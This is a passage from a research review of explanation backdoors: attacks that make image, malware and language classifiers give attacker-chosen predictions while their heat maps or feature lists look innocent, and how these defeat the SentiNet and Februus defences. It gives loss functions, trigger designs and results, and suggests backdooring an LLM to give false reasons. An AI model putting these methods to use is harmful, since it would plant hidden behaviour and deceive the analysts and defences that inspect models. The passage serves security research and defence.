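This doesn't make gradient maps safe, because they came very close to the square and, with DSSIM, even closer to the random pattern. The more consistent weakness is in the clean gradient maps, which differed from the originals far more than the clean maps of the other two methods did.

### Which forgeries would pass

Noppel and colleagues concede that an analyst would notice the square, because no model without a backdoor would explain a photograph with a neat geometric shape. They expect the analyst to mistake the random pattern for a malfunction and set the image aside instead of investigating it. That could work for a single image, but the pattern is fixed and the Grad-CAM maps reproduced it with hardly any variation, so anyone who compared two triggered images would see the same blotches in both.

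Noppel and colleagues also think an exactly inverted explanation would be obvious on images, because the background lights up and the object goes dark. They think it could go unnoticed in fields where analysts have time to check only the ten or so most important features.

None of the three targets makes "automobile" look like a reasonable answer for a picture of a dog. The experiments therefore show that an attacker can control the map, but not that the map would convince anyone, and Noppel and colleagues did not test it on people. A soft blob in the middle of the picture, where the object usually is, might be a more believable fixed target. An attacker should be able to produce one, given how well Grad-CAM reproduced an arbitrary pattern of 8 × 8 cells.

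### Malware that passes as harmless

The false evidence is more convincing in an experiment on Android malware, where it consists of named features instead of an image region. Noppel and colleagues attacked a classifier based on Drebin, a system that examines apps without running them. Drebin records the permissions an app requests, the system functions it calls, the events it responds to and the network addresses in its code.

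The data contained 116,993 benign and 12,735 malicious apps. The classifier was a neural network with two hidden layers of 200 neurons each. Noppel and colleagues trained it on apps from 2014 and tested it on apps from 2015 and 2016, so the backdoor had to work on software newer than the training data.

The trigger had to leave the malware working, which ruled out removing permissions or function calls. Noppel and colleagues used web addresses, because a developer can add one to an app's code without affecting anything else. The address doesn't have to exist, since Drebin never runs the app or contacts the address, but it has no effect unless it is on the fixed list of features that the classifier takes as input. They chose the ten addresses that occurred least often in the training data, because an innocent app is very unlikely to contain all ten by accident.

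For the target explanation, they took the ten features most common in benign apps. They used Simple Gradients and MSE because Grad-CAM and DSSIM rely on spatial arrangement, which app features don't have. The table shows the ten most important features for one malicious app, com.CatHead.ad, before and after they added the addresses.

| Rank | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
|---|---|---|
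| 1 | Permission to display windows over other apps | Permission to check the network state |
| 2 | Responds when an app is removed | Looks up package information |
| 3 | Creates shortcuts | Prints error details |
| 4 | A screen named com.fivefeiwo.coverscreen.SA | Reads or writes external storage |
| 5 | Looks up the phone's cell location | Uses Base64 encoding |
| 6 | Permission to read the phone's state | Requests a system service |
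| 7 | Prints error details | Permission to use the internet |
| 8 | Requests a system service | Checks the active network connection |
| 9 | Executes system commands | Appears in the app launcher |
| 10 | Permission to check the network state | Has a main entry point |

The features on the left would give a malware analyst several things to investigate. Those on the right appear in almost any app, and they include none of the ten addresses that caused the verdict. These features are so common that most malicious apps will contain them, so an analyst who checks the list against the code would find little wrong with it.

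Noppel and colleagues measured the forgery by the overlap between two top-ten lists:

$$\text{IS}(r_0, r_1) = \frac{|\text{Top}_{10}(r_0) \cap \text{Top}_{10}(r_1)|}{10}$$

Averaged over ten repetitions of the attack, the classifier labeled 100% of the malicious apps with the trigger as benign, and the explanations for those apps had an overlap of 0.999 with the target list. Without the trigger, the overlap between the backdoored and original models' explanations was 0.883, so about nine of the ten features were the same. These figures need a baseline, since some overlap exists without any attack. In the example, three features appear in both columns, so that app started with an overlap of 0.3.

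On apps without the trigger, the backdoored models caught more malicious apps than the original model but also raised more false alarms. Recall (the share of malicious apps that the model flags) rose from 0.700 to 0.810, while precision (the share of flagged apps that are malicious) fell from 0.659 to 0.574. For every 100 malicious apps in the test data, the original model caught 70 and raised about 36 false alarms, while the backdoored models caught 81 and raised about 60. These changes nearly cancel out in the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and was 0.672 for the backdoored models and 0.679 for the original.

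Noppel and colleagues write that the new models favour the benign class because they were fine-tuned on malware labelled as benign. But the models flag about a third more apps as malware than before, possibly because Noppel and colleagues quadrupled the malware in the training mix. An operator whose classifier had been secretly replaced might notice the extra false alarms.

In this example, keeping the original explanation would be useless to the attacker. An analyst would see a verdict of "benign" next to the left-hand list, which shows that the app looks up the phone's location and executes system commands.

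Inverting the original explanation would not help much either. Most features have no importance for a given app, so they would all tie for the top score after inversion, and the ten that the analyst sees would be arbitrary. A fixed list of ordinary features is a better disguise, but it matters only if someone reviews apps that the classifier has passed as benign. A busy analyst may look only at the flagged ones.

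### Misleading LIME, SHAP and RISE

An attacker can mislead black-box explanation methods, which don't use gradients, by shaping the probabilities they rely on. *Model-Manipulation Attacks Against Black-Box Explanations* (Hegde, Noppel and Wressnegger, 2024) introduced Makrut, an attack on LIME. Makrut exploits the fact that users usually judge a model by the class it predicts, while LIME fits its linear model to the probability of that class. The attacker can change the probabilities a great deal without changing any predicted class.

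One of Makrut's three versions uses a trigger. According to Noppel, it moves importance away from the trigger and towards the opposite corner of the picture. The other two hide relevant or sensitive features without a trigger.

An invented example shows how much freedom the attacker has. Suppose a ten-class model sees a dog with a trigger in one corner, and LIME greys out only two segments, the trigger and the opposite corner. The attacker gives the four possible copies these probabilities:

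| Trigger | Opposite corner | Probability of "automobile" | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|
| visible | visible | 0.90 | automobile |
| visible | grey | 0.15 | automobile |
| grey | visible | 0.45 | dog |
| grey | grey | 0.05 | dog |

In the second row, "automobile" is the top class with a probability of only 0.15 because the other nine classes share the rest about equally. In the third row, "dog" is the top class with 0.50. The trigger alone decides the top class in all four copies. But greying out the trigger lowers the automobile probability by 0.275 on average, while greying out the opposite corner lowers it by 0.575. If LIME weights the copies equally, its map will rate the irrelevant corner as about twice as important as the trigger.

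With only two classes, the attacker couldn't reverse the order in this way. The second copy would need an automobile probability above 0.5 and the third below 0.5, so the trigger would always get the larger weight. To reverse the order, the attacker would have to let the model predict the wrong class on some of the greyed-out copies. This would do the attacker little harm in practice, since nobody measures a model's accuracy on half-grey pictures.

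Mia and Pritom (2025), in *Explainable but Vulnerable*, a study of attacks on explanations in cybersecurity, give the training loss for Makrut as

$$L(x, y;\theta) = \lambda_1 L_{CE} + \lambda_2 \sum L_{\text{LIME}}$$

The first term keeps the predicted classes correct. The second pushes the probabilities for LIME's altered copies of the input towards values that produce the target explanation. Since LIME uses only the model's outputs, the attacker doesn't need the second derivatives that made gradient maps awkward to attack.

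Mia and Pritom rate the attack as hard to carry out because the attacker must have access to the model and know LIME's settings. Noppel's summary suggests that the second requirement is less strict than it sounds, because the attacks also worked when the victim cut up the image or altered the segments in a different way. Hegde and colleagues tested the attacks on Imagenette, a set of photographs from ten ImageNet classes, and on COMPAS, a table of data about criminal defendants.

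Noppel also reports successful attacks on SHAP and, with slight changes, on RISE. RISE covers the picture with many random masks and averages them, giving more weight to those that leave the class probability high. Like LIME and SHAP, it depends on the model's outputs for altered inputs, which explains why one approach can mislead all three. The summary doesn't include success rates or specify which of the three versions worked on SHAP and RISE, so its evidence for the trigger-based attack is clearest for LIME.

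The attacker may not need access to the model. Hegde and colleagues also carried out Makrut attacks by poisoning only the training data. They added images altered the way LIME alters them and chose labels to suit the attack. Each label names a class rather than a probability, but an attacker can set a probability by choosing what share of the images gets each label. If 45% of the poisoned images with a certain pattern of grey segments are labelled "automobile" and the rest have other labels, training will push the model's automobile probability for that pattern towards 0.45.

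An older attack misleads LIME and SHAP without any trigger in the input. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built racially biased classifiers whose explanations looked innocuous. Each system includes a detector that distinguishes real inputs from the altered copies that LIME and SHAP generate. It uses the biased classifier for real inputs and a harmless one for the copies, so the explanation describes the harmless classifier.

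Mia and Pritom count this attack as both a way of hiding bias and a backdoor, since the altered copies act somewhat like a trigger. But the attack makes explanations false for every input, and the attacker never adds a pattern to one, so it is not an explanation backdoor in the sense used here. Makrut also differs in that it leaves the system intact and changes only the model's parameters.

### Text, graphs and transformers

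Drebin is the main test of a dual attack on data other than images. Mia and Pritom examined six attacks on data about phishing, malware, network intrusion and fraudulent websites, but they chose only attacks that leave the prediction unchanged. The credit-default backdoor also left the prediction unchanged. In the 2026 dissertation, Noppel reviewed earlier explanation backdoors, named none against text, graphs or transformers, and left other domains to future work.

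Graph neural networks classify structures made of nodes and links, such as molecules. A method called GNNExplainer finds the part of a graph that matters most for a prediction. *Explainability-based Backdoor Attacks Against Graph Neural Networks* (2021) describes an attacker who uses GNNExplainer to decide where in a graph to insert the trigger. A randomly placed trigger is likely to overwrite a part that matters for the prediction, which makes the tampering easier to detect. The attacker doesn't try to control what GNNExplainer later shows the victim.

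*Defending Against Backdoor Attack on Graph Nerual Network by Explainability* (2022) proposes using an explanation to find the most influential part of a suspicious graph and then deleting it. If that part is the trigger, deleting it sharply changes the prediction and cleans the graph. A dual attack could defeat this defense by directing the explanation to a harmless part. Deleting that part would change the prediction little and leave the trigger in place.

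The known attacks on the explanations of vision transformers alter the input instead of the model. *eXIAA*, for example, changed the explanation maps of the transformer ViT-B16 without changing its parameters. The training loss for explanation backdoors isn't specific to convolutional networks, though. It requires only an explanation method whose output changes smoothly with the model's parameters, and the transformer methods that use gradients and attention weights should largely meet that condition. Text should not be a fundamental obstacle either. Words can't be altered by tiny amounts, which makes attacks that perturb inputs harder, but a backdoor attacker changes the model instead. The Drebin attack already worked on features that are either present or absent.

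*When Backdoors Speak* (2024) studies the explanations that backdoored large language models write for their own predictions. In one experiment, LLaMA 3-8B classified film reviews as positive or negative. It was right on 97% of clean reviews, and a trigger word forced the attacker's answer in 95% of cases. This was an ordinary backdoor, because the attacker controlled only the answer. Forging the explanation as well might be simpler than forging a heat map, because a written explanation is more output from the same model. An attacker could fine-tune the model on triggered examples that pair the wrong answer with a false reason.

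## Triggers that change the prediction and keep the normal explanation

In an explanation-preserving attack, the trigger makes the model predict the attacker's class, but the heat map looks the same as it would without the trigger. Noppel and colleagues call this full disguise. An analyst checking why the model classified a picture of a dog as "automobile" sees a heat map that highlights the dog's head and not the trigger patch in the corner.

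There is no single target explanation in this attack. For a clean training image $x$ and its triggered copy $x \oplus T$, the attacker sets

$$r_x = r_{x \oplus T} = h(x;\theta_{\text{orig}})$$

The original model's map for the clean image is the target for both the clean image and its triggered copy. Only the labels differ, since the clean image keeps its own and the triggered copy gets the target class. The training loss is the same as for the other explanation backdoors.

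This is a harder task for the network than a dual attack with a fixed target, where the network can ignore the object as soon as it detects the trigger. Here the network has to ignore the object when predicting the class but still follow it in the map. An analyst normally looks at the map for the predicted class, so the "automobile" map of the triggered picture has to match the "dog" map of the clean one.

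### The same picture with two different backdoors

Noppel and colleagues used Grad-CAM to compare this attack with an ordinary backdoor on a picture of a dog. For the clean picture, the original model predicts "dog" and the map highlights the head. When the patch is in the corner, a model with an ordinary backdoor predicts "automobile" and its map highlights the patch.

The explanation-preserving model predicts the wrong class with the same confidence, giving "automobile" a probability of 1.000 and "dog" 0.000, but its map still highlights the head. The MSE between this map and the original is 0.078, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.96. Without the trigger, the MSE is 0.034.

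In a hypothetical network with two grid cells, one cell covers the dog's head and the other covers the patch in the corner. The automobile score is twice the sum of their activations. If the patch raises either cell to 5 while the other stays at 0, the score is 10. Grad-CAM gives 10 to the raised cell and 0 to the other, so the same prediction can come with a map that highlights either the head or the patch.

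A patch in the corner can affect a cell over the head because cells deep in a network depend on a wide area of the picture. In a ResNet20, each cell of the last grid can depend on a region 81 pixels across, while a CIFAR-10 picture is 32 pixels wide. Grad-CAM treats each cell as evidence about the part of the picture directly beneath it. That is often roughly right in a normally trained network, but the architecture doesn't guarantee it, and fine-tuning may hide the patch by making cells elsewhere respond to it. A trigger stays hidden from plain gradients only if it changes the score without changing its slopes, as the flat-ended curve did in the three-input model.

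Noppel credits Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov with an earlier explanation-preserving backdoor, published in 2021. They added a penalty on the activation maps of the penultimate layer to evade a defence that uses Grad-CAM. The 2023 paper had claimed to be the first to control predictions and explanations together through a trigger. The dissertation claims only the first extensive demonstration of dual attacks, which seems fairer.

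An attacker needs to keep the explanation normal only if it would otherwise reveal the trigger, and the evidence on whether it would is mixed. In *Beyond Small Patches* (2026), Grad-CAM maps of traffic signs and ImageNet pictures concentrated around the inserted patches. But Subramanya (2024), in *A Closer Look at Robustness of Vision Transformers to Backdoor*, found that explanation methods highlight triggers in transformers but not in convolutional networks. That can't be true of every convolutional network, because Grad-CAM covered the trigger almost completely in Noppel's experiments, which used a ResNet20. The result probably depends on the trigger, the explanation method and the overlap measure as well as the architecture.

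### How well the disguise works

Noppel and colleagues trained six explanation-preserving models on CIFAR-10, again with "automobile" as the target class. The untouched network had an accuracy of 91.9%.

| Measure | Method attacked | Accuracy, clean | Map dissimilarity, clean | Attack success rate | Map dissimilarity, triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSE | Simple Gradients | 91.6% | 0.393 | 100% | 0.612 |
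| MSE | Grad-CAM | 91.3% | 0.071 | 99.9% | 0.113 |
| MSE | Relevance-CAM | 90.9% | 0.082 | 99.8% | 0.121 |
| DSSIM | Simple Gradients | 91.9% | 0.140 | 100% | 0.197 |
| DSSIM | Grad-CAM | 91.2% | 0.037 | 99.9% | 0.082 |
| DSSIM | Relevance-CAM | 91.1% | 0.058 | 100% | 0.111 |

The trigger almost always forced the class, and accuracy on clean images fell by at most one percentage point. For Grad-CAM and Relevance-CAM, the maps of triggered images had a correlation of about 0.94 with the original maps of the clean versions. The mean Grad-CAM error was 0.113, higher than the 0.029 for the dual attack's square, as one would expect when every image has its own target. The standard deviation was larger than the mean, at 0.18, so a minority of the maps must be much further from normal than the average suggests.

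The attack preserved the normal explanations better on the German traffic signs. All six models assigned every triggered sign from another class to the target class, and the Grad-CAM maps closely matched the normal ones, with an error of 0.034 and a correlation of 0.98. Accuracy on clean signs was 96.6–97.8%, compared with 98.4% before the attack. A traffic sign usually fills the middle of its picture, so the normal maps may vary less from one image to the next and be easier to learn.

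### Whether gradients make a worse disguise

Simple Gradients has by far the largest errors in the table. An MSE of 0.612 corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.7, yet Noppel and colleagues judge from the pictures that the maps look very similar. These can both be true because a gradient map consists of scattered bright points and MSE compares maps pixel by pixel. If every point moved one pixel to the side, a person would hardly notice, but the error could approach 2, the value for unrelated maps.

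Much of the error is present without the trigger. The manipulated model's gradient maps for clean images are 0.393 away from the originals, and the trigger increases this distance by a factor of about 1.6. The factor is also 1.6 for Grad-CAM, and it is 1.5 for Relevance-CAM. By this measure, a triggered image stands out from the model's other images about as much with gradients as with the other two methods.

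A later experiment in the dissertation allows a comparison with ordinary backdoors. Noppel rescaled its maps to run from 0 to 1, so the errors are much smaller than those in the table and can't be compared with them. For Grad-CAM, the maps of triggered images differed from normal by 0.124 with an ordinary backdoor and by 0.015 with an explanation-preserving one. For Simple Gradients, the error fell only from 0.028 to 0.023. Part of the 0.028 may come from differences between training runs rather than from the trigger, because Noppel trained the ordinary backdoored networks from scratch, and two runs never give quite the same maps.

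The attack therefore reproduces gradient maps less faithfully and improves on an ordinary backdoor only slightly. But plain gradients barely highlight the trigger even without the disguise, so the higher error is a poor guide to whether an analyst would find the patch. The disguise matters most for Grad-CAM, where it works well enough to defeat the Grad-CAM-based defences SentiNet and Februus.

### Hiding an adversarial example behind a trigger

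An attacker can also use a backdoor to control either the prediction or the explanation, and perturb each input separately to control the other. In their experiment with adversarial examples of dogs, Noppel and colleagues used a perturbation meant to change the prediction from "dog" to "cat" and a trigger to control the Grad-CAM map. The perturbation could change each colour value by at most 8 of 255 levels.

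With the trigger in place, the perturbation succeeded on 66–68% of the pictures. The rate was slightly lower when the researchers added the trigger last, probably because it then overwrote the perturbation on 16 of the 1,024 pixels.

With this split, the attacker doesn't have to choose the wrong class during training and can pick a different one for every picture. The attack is less reliable than the backdoors in the six explanation-preserving CIFAR-10 models, which had success rates of at least 99.8%. The true gap may be smaller, because the researchers used only seven steps to compute each perturbation, while Zhang and colleagues used hundreds. The experiment also used a fixed square as the target explanation, so it hid the cause of the error without making the map look normal.

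### Composite attacks

In the 2025 workshop paper *Composite Explanation-Aware Attacks*, which became a chapter of the dissertation, Noppel and Wressnegger reversed the roles by using an ordinary backdoor to control the prediction and a perturbation to control the map. The attack can give the analyst the same combination of a wrong class and a normal map, though it is not strictly an explanation backdoor.

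In Noppel's CIFAR-10 experiments, the attacker plants the backdoor by adding triggered copies of 1% of the training images. The victim then trains the network in the ordinary way, with a loss the attacker doesn't control.

Once the model is in use, the attacker adds the trigger to an image and computes a perturbation δ for the rest of the picture:

$$\tilde{x} = (x \oplus T) + \delta, \qquad \min_{\delta}\; (1-\lambda)\, L_{CE}(\tilde{x}, t;\tilde\theta) + \lambda\, \text{MSE}\big(h(\tilde{x};\tilde\theta),\, r_x\big)$$

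δ must be zero on the trigger's pixels and may change other colour values by at most 8 of 255 levels. The search takes 500 steps, the first 100 of which work only on the map. As in the other attacks, Noppel smooths the ReLUs during the search and restores them before measuring the result.

Normal explanation maps are harder to obtain than in the earlier attack because the victim trains on poisoned data from the start, so no untampered version of the model exists. The attacker has to train a clean network with the same architecture and use its maps as targets.

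The table compares four attacks, all of which except the ordinary backdoor are meant to keep the normal map. The map errors are mean squared errors on maps scaled from 0 to 1. The success rates include images already in the target class, so an untouched model would score 10%.

| Attack | Success, Simple Gradients | Map error, Simple Gradients | Success, Grad-CAM | Map error, Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
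| Ordinary backdoor | 99.6% | 0.028 | 99.6% | 0.124 |
| ADV² (perturbation only) | 48.5% | 0.015 | 31.0% | 0.005 |
| Explanation backdoor | 99.9% | 0.023 | 100% | 0.015 |
| Composite attack | 100% | 0.006 | 100% | 0.001 |

The composite attack was best on both counts. It also reproduced the normal map of another, randomly chosen photograph, with errors of 0.007 for Simple Gradients and 0.001 for Grad-CAM. An attacker could therefore pick a map that suits the particular picture and the wrong class. An explanation backdoor doesn't allow this, because the attacker fixes the rule for its maps during training.

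For unnatural targets, the explanation backdoor was more accurate than the composite attack on Grad-CAM. Its error was 0.047 versus 0.073 for the bright square, and 0.004 versus 0.025 for a small bright patch in the corner opposite the trigger. On Simple Gradients, the composite attack was closer to both targets.

ADV² almost always succeeded for Zhang and colleagues, but it does surprisingly badly here. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values to adjust, about a fiftieth of the number in their ImageNet pictures. Noppel's version also starts with steps that optimise only the map, whereas Zhang's started with the prediction. A clean picture already has the normal map, so these steps achieve nothing when the goal is to keep it. The comparison probably understates what perturbations can do alone.

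### How much of the trigger still shows

A map with a small average error could still reveal the trigger, so Noppel also measured what share of the trigger's pixels the map marks as important. The target map in this test was the one with the small bright patch in the opposite corner, which moves importance as far from the trigger as possible.

| Method | Attack | 10% threshold | 30% threshold | 50% threshold |
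|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Ordinary backdoor | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Grad-CAM | Explanation backdoor | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Grad-CAM | Composite attack | 39% | 15% | 5% |
| Simple Gradients | Ordinary backdoor | 25% | 9% | 2% |
| Simple Gradients | Explanation backdoor | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Simple Gradients | Composite attack | 5% | 0% | 0% |

The explanation backdoor hid the trigger completely from Grad-CAM, while the composite attack left more than a third of it marked at the lowest threshold, so a defender who cuts out everything above 10% would still remove part of the patch. According to Noppel, the other targets, including the normal map, hid the trigger less well than the one in this comparison.

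The remaining traces probably arise because the perturbation isn't allowed to change anything near the trigger. Noppel noticed that the forged maps were least accurate there and tested whether untouched areas are harder to forge in general. The test used ADV² on three clean models, with the square as the target explanation, and perturbed all but one quadrant of each picture. It was repeated with each quadrant left untouched on each model, so the position of the square can't explain the result.

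| Method | Untouched quadrant | Neighbouring quadrants | Opposite quadrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Gradients | 0.199 | 0.135 and 0.135 | 0.132 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.137 | 0.104 and 0.105 | 0.099 |

The map error in the untouched quadrant was about 50% larger than elsewhere for Simple Gradients and about a third larger for Grad-CAM. The attacker can still influence the map there, but less precisely. This is a problem for a composite attack, because the attacker most needs to hide the one area they must leave untouched.

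Explanation backdoors have the opposite tendency. While fine-tuning a backdoor against Grad-CAM, Noppel tracked the map error in each quadrant over the first 500 batches and repeated the run with the trigger in every corner. The map reached its target first in the quadrant with the trigger and last in the opposite quadrant. In both experiments, the map was easiest to forge near whatever the attacker had added to the picture. In a backdoor attack, that addition is the trigger, which may help explain why the backdoor hides it so thoroughly.

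### What the split costs and what it saves

The composite attack needs the parameters of the model it is used on. Noppel tested this by computing perturbed images on one poisoned network and feeding them to two others with the same architecture and trigger. The trigger still forced the target class at least 99.8% of the time, but the attack no longer produced the forged maps. With the normal map as the target, the Grad-CAM error rose from 0.001 to 0.107, close to the 0.124 of an ordinary backdoor. The Simple Gradients error rose from 0.006 to 0.027, which is no better than an ordinary backdoor.

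ADV² also mostly failed to control the prediction on the other networks, with success rates of 11–16%, compared with 10% for an untouched model. Noppel didn't design the perturbations to transfer, though, and Abdukhamidov and colleagues found that attackers who can query the target model have done better on transformers.

The attacker also has to run a new search for every image and then control its exact pixel values, neither of which an explanation backdoor requires after training. A sticker on a traffic sign can serve as a backdoor trigger, but a perturbation of a few brightness levels is unlikely to survive being printed and photographed.

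In return, the attacker no longer has to control the training, which is useful because poisoned data alone has barely worked against the maps of white-box methods. The attacker can also wait to forge the explanation until they know which explanation method the victim uses. If a filter removes the perturbation, the attack still forces the wrong class, but Grad-CAM will probably show the patch.

The attacker needs the finished model's parameters to compute the perturbations, but someone who can only add images to a training set would not normally see them. Meeting both requirements is easiest when a developer trains on images collected from the internet and then publishes the model for download, because anyone could put poisoned images online and later compute the perturbations from the published parameters.

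## Can explanations be used to screen inputs?

An attacker has reason to disguise a trigger only if someone checks heat maps before acting on predictions. The argument for checking them has four steps:

1. An attack works through some part of the input.
2. The heat map marks the parts that the prediction depends on.
3. An attacked input therefore has an unusual heat map.
4. A person or a program can recognise an unusual map.

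In *SentiNet*, Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino (2018) built a detector that uses explanations to screen inputs. They argue that a trigger that forces the same class on any picture has to outweigh everything else in the picture, so it must affect the model unusually strongly. Making the trigger more reliable should therefore also make it easier to find. Noppel and Wressnegger agree that explanations could become an effective tool against attacks, but only if attackers can't mislead the explanation method.

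### Triggers that cover the whole picture

SentiNet looks for triggers that occupy a small connected area and work on many images. Many triggers don't fit that description. The photo filter Fang and Choromanska used changes the colours everywhere, and a blended trigger mixes a faint second picture into the whole image. Even a perfect heat map can't separate such a trigger from the object, because both occupy the same pixels. Cutting out every pixel the trigger changed would remove the whole image.

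The same problem affects defences that use the attention weights of vision transformers. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues, 2026) reports that two such defences look for outliers in the attention maps and work well only against patch triggers. The paper's experiments suggest that this is because a trigger such as a faint Hello Kitty picture covering the whole image puts a different piece of the picture in each part, so the network has to detect different features in different places.

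Large patches pose a milder version of the problem. Chou and colleagues found that a partly transparent patch covering more than about a third of the picture could escape SentiNet and still succeed around 90% of the time. Splitting the trigger into pieces helped the attacker much less. With two patches on each picture, SentiNet's masks covered substantial parts of both in 97.4% of cases.

An attack works through some part of the input, but screening also requires that part to be small enough to remove or test separately. Stickers and other physical objects usually meet this condition, and SentiNet and Februus were designed for such triggers.

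### How SentiNet tests a suspicious region

A small bright region in a heat map isn't suspicious in itself, since a bird in a large sky produces one too. SentiNet therefore uses the map only to choose a region, and then tests what that region does to other pictures. It checks each input in four steps:

1. It cuts the image into segments, classifies each one separately, and notes the most confident classes other than the model's prediction. For ImageNet pictures it keeps two.
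2. It computes a Grad-CAM map for the predicted class and marks everything above 15% of the maximum. It does the same for the other classes and subtracts their marked areas, which should remove the real object and leave the trigger.
3. It pastes the remaining region onto clean test images and counts how many of them change to the suspicious input's class. It then repeats the test with random noise in place of the region's contents and records the model's average confidence.
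4. It compares the two numbers with those for clean inputs, and flags the input if they lie too far outside the normal range.

SentiNet uses the noise test because a large region can cause errors just by covering the objects in the test images. Suppose a small corner patch makes the model classify 95 of 100 test images as "automobile", while noise of the same size leaves the model's confidence at 0.9. The contents of the patch must be responsible, so SentiNet raises an alarm. If a large region changes the model's prediction on 60 images but noise lowers the confidence to 0.3, the region may just be hiding the objects.

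Chou and colleagues tested SentiNet on two backdoored models and one ordinary model. The attack on the ordinary model used an adversarial patch, a sticker computed to make an untampered classifier label an image as a toaster. The detection rates include only attacks that changed the prediction.

| Attack | Attacks detected | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Square trigger, face recognition | 99.2% | 0.3% |
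| Yellow flower on stop signs | 85.0% | 13.1% |
| Adversarial patch, ImageNet | 98.5% | 4.8% |
| Printed adversarial patch beside a banana, video | 93.7% | 9.8% |

They attribute the weak result on stop signs to that network's coarser Grad-CAM maps, which probably included parts of the sign along with the flower.

### How Februus removes the trigger

A self-driving car has to react to the sign in front of it, so rejecting a suspicious input doesn't help. Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe (2019) therefore designed *Februus* to clean every input instead of deciding which ones are attacks. Februus computes the Grad-CAM map for the predicted class, removes the region where the map exceeds a threshold, and fills the hole with plausible content. The model then classifies the repaired image.

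Cutting out the region and leaving a grey box can lower accuracy by ten percentage points, so Februus repairs the picture with a generative adversarial network. One part of this network fills the hole, while others learn to tell repaired pictures from real ones. One of these examines the whole picture and another only the repaired area. Training needs clean images but no labels.

The defender doesn't know how large the trigger is, so Doan and colleagues used clean images to set the threshold, removing as much as they could while keeping the loss of accuracy below two percentage points. On CIFAR-10, Februus reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 0.25%, and the model classified 90.1% of the repaired images correctly. On two sets of traffic signs and a set of faces, the success rate fell to between 0% and 0.12%. The whole process took at most 30 milliseconds per image, compared with about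 2.5 seconds for SentiNet.

Februus was less effective against a trigger that worked only on some people's faces. Doan and colleagues trained the backdoor on 50 of 170 identities, and Februus reduced the backdoor's success rate on those identities from 98% to 15%. The prediction depended on the trigger and the face together, which may have spread the importance over both.

### What happened in 2023

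Noppel and colleagues tested both defences on CIFAR-10 against their explanation-preserving backdoor, which the table compares with an ordinary backdoor. The two disguised models differ in the measure used to train their heat maps. The SentiNet results use its usual 15% threshold.

| Test | Ordinary backdoor | Disguised, MSE | Disguised, DSSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SentiNet: overlap of mask and trigger | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.009 |
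| SentiNet: distance between clean and triggered inputs | 0.833 | 0.450 | 0.424 |
| SentiNet: accuracy in telling them apart | 99.4% | 61.2% | 65.0% |
| Attack success before Februus | 100% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Attack success after Februus | 6.3% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Model accuracy before Februus | 92.5% | 91.4% | 91.9% |
| Model accuracy after Februus | 85.6% | 84.0% | 84.7% |

SentiNet fails because it tests the wrong region. The map for "automobile" highlights the dog's head, so SentiNet pastes the head onto other pictures, and the model doesn't classify them as automobiles. Subtracting the other classes' maps may make detection even harder, because if SentiNet also proposes "dog", the two maps will cover much the same area and subtraction will leave almost nothing to test.

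The second row gives the Jensen-Shannon distance between clean and triggered inputs, based on the two numbers SentiNet collects for each input. With natural logarithms, this distance can't exceed $\sqrt{\ln 2} \approx 0.833$. The ordinary backdoor reached that maximum, so the numbers for its triggered inputs had practically no overlap with those for clean ones. The distances for the disguised backdoors are harder to interpret, because two random samples from the same distribution would also differ somewhat.

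Noppel and colleagues trained a classifier on inputs with and without the trigger to measure how well the two could be told apart. This made the task easier than it would be for a real defender, who has no triggered examples to learn from. Even so, the ten accuracy results for the disguised backdoors, across five thresholds, were between 56% and 65%, where guessing gives 50%. A faint trace of the trigger may therefore remain, but each test used only 80 inputs.

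Februus cut out and repainted part of the dog but left the trigger in place. This reduced accuracy by about seven points and gave no protection. Februus also performed worse against the ordinary backdoor here than in its original evaluation, where it cut the attack's success rate to 0.25%. But better repainting wouldn't help if the trigger is outside the repainted area.

The test covers one dataset, one small network and one kind of trigger. But a single successful attack is enough to refute the claim that Grad-CAM will expose any small patch. The defences should also have withstood this attack, because Doan and colleagues explicitly assume an attacker with full control of training.

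### Why the earlier tests missed this

Both defences had passed tests against attackers who knew how they worked. Chou and colleagues tried to manipulate Grad-CAM's heatmap by changing the input. Noise over the whole image could produce almost any heatmap, but they excluded this attack because their attacker controls only a small area. Noise confined to one corner changed the heatmap only near that corner. They also computed patches meant to make the model predict the wrong class without showing up in the heatmap. With the best balance between these two goals, only about 10% of attempts achieved both.

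Chou and colleagues concluded that hiding a patch from Grad-CAM weakens the attack. That is a reasonable reading of the results for a fixed model, but two of the three attacks in their main evaluation used models that an attacker had already manipulated. An attacker who can set the model's parameters can also choose how the Grad-CAM map responds to the patch. When discussing a later stage, they noted that an attacker could train the model to react to SentiNet's noise pattern, and they advised choosing the pattern after training. They didn't apply the same reasoning to Grad-CAM.

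Doan and colleagues did test an attacker who trains the model against Grad-CAM. They added a penalty on the size of the Grad-CAM map for triggered images:

$$L = L_{CE} + \gamma\, \|h(x \oplus T;\theta)\|^2$$

A small γ left the trigger visible. A large γ reduced accuracy and attack success, and lowered the model's average confidence to below 20%. They concluded that hiding the trigger conflicts with using it.

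The choice of penalty may explain much of this. Their test used ResNet18, which averages each of its final activation maps and adds up the averages with weights $v_{k,c}$ and a constant $b_c$ to get the raw score for class $c$:

$$l_c = b_c + \sum_k v_{k,c}\,\frac{1}{|L|}\sum_i a_{k,i}$$

The gradient of this score with respect to any cell of map $k$ is $v_{k,c}/|L|$, which is also the weight Grad-CAM gives the map. Adding up the Grad-CAM values of all cells therefore gives

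$$\sum_i \sum_k \frac{v_{k,c}}{|L|}\, a_{k,i} = l_c - b_c$$

Februus sets negative cells to zero, which can only increase the total. If the penalty pushes every cell to zero, the score for the target class can't rise above the constant $b_c$. The model can then favour that class only by lowering the other scores, so a loss of confidence is unsurprising.

Noppel and colleagues rescale each map before comparing it with the target, and they don't ask for an empty map. The total importance can therefore stay as large as the prediction requires, as long as it appears away from the trigger. This argument doesn't cover everything Doan and colleagues tried, because they mention similar trends when they forced the map away from the trigger or made it random. Noppel and colleagues succeeded with both kinds of target, so those failures probably resulted from the training settings.

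### Whether a person would notice

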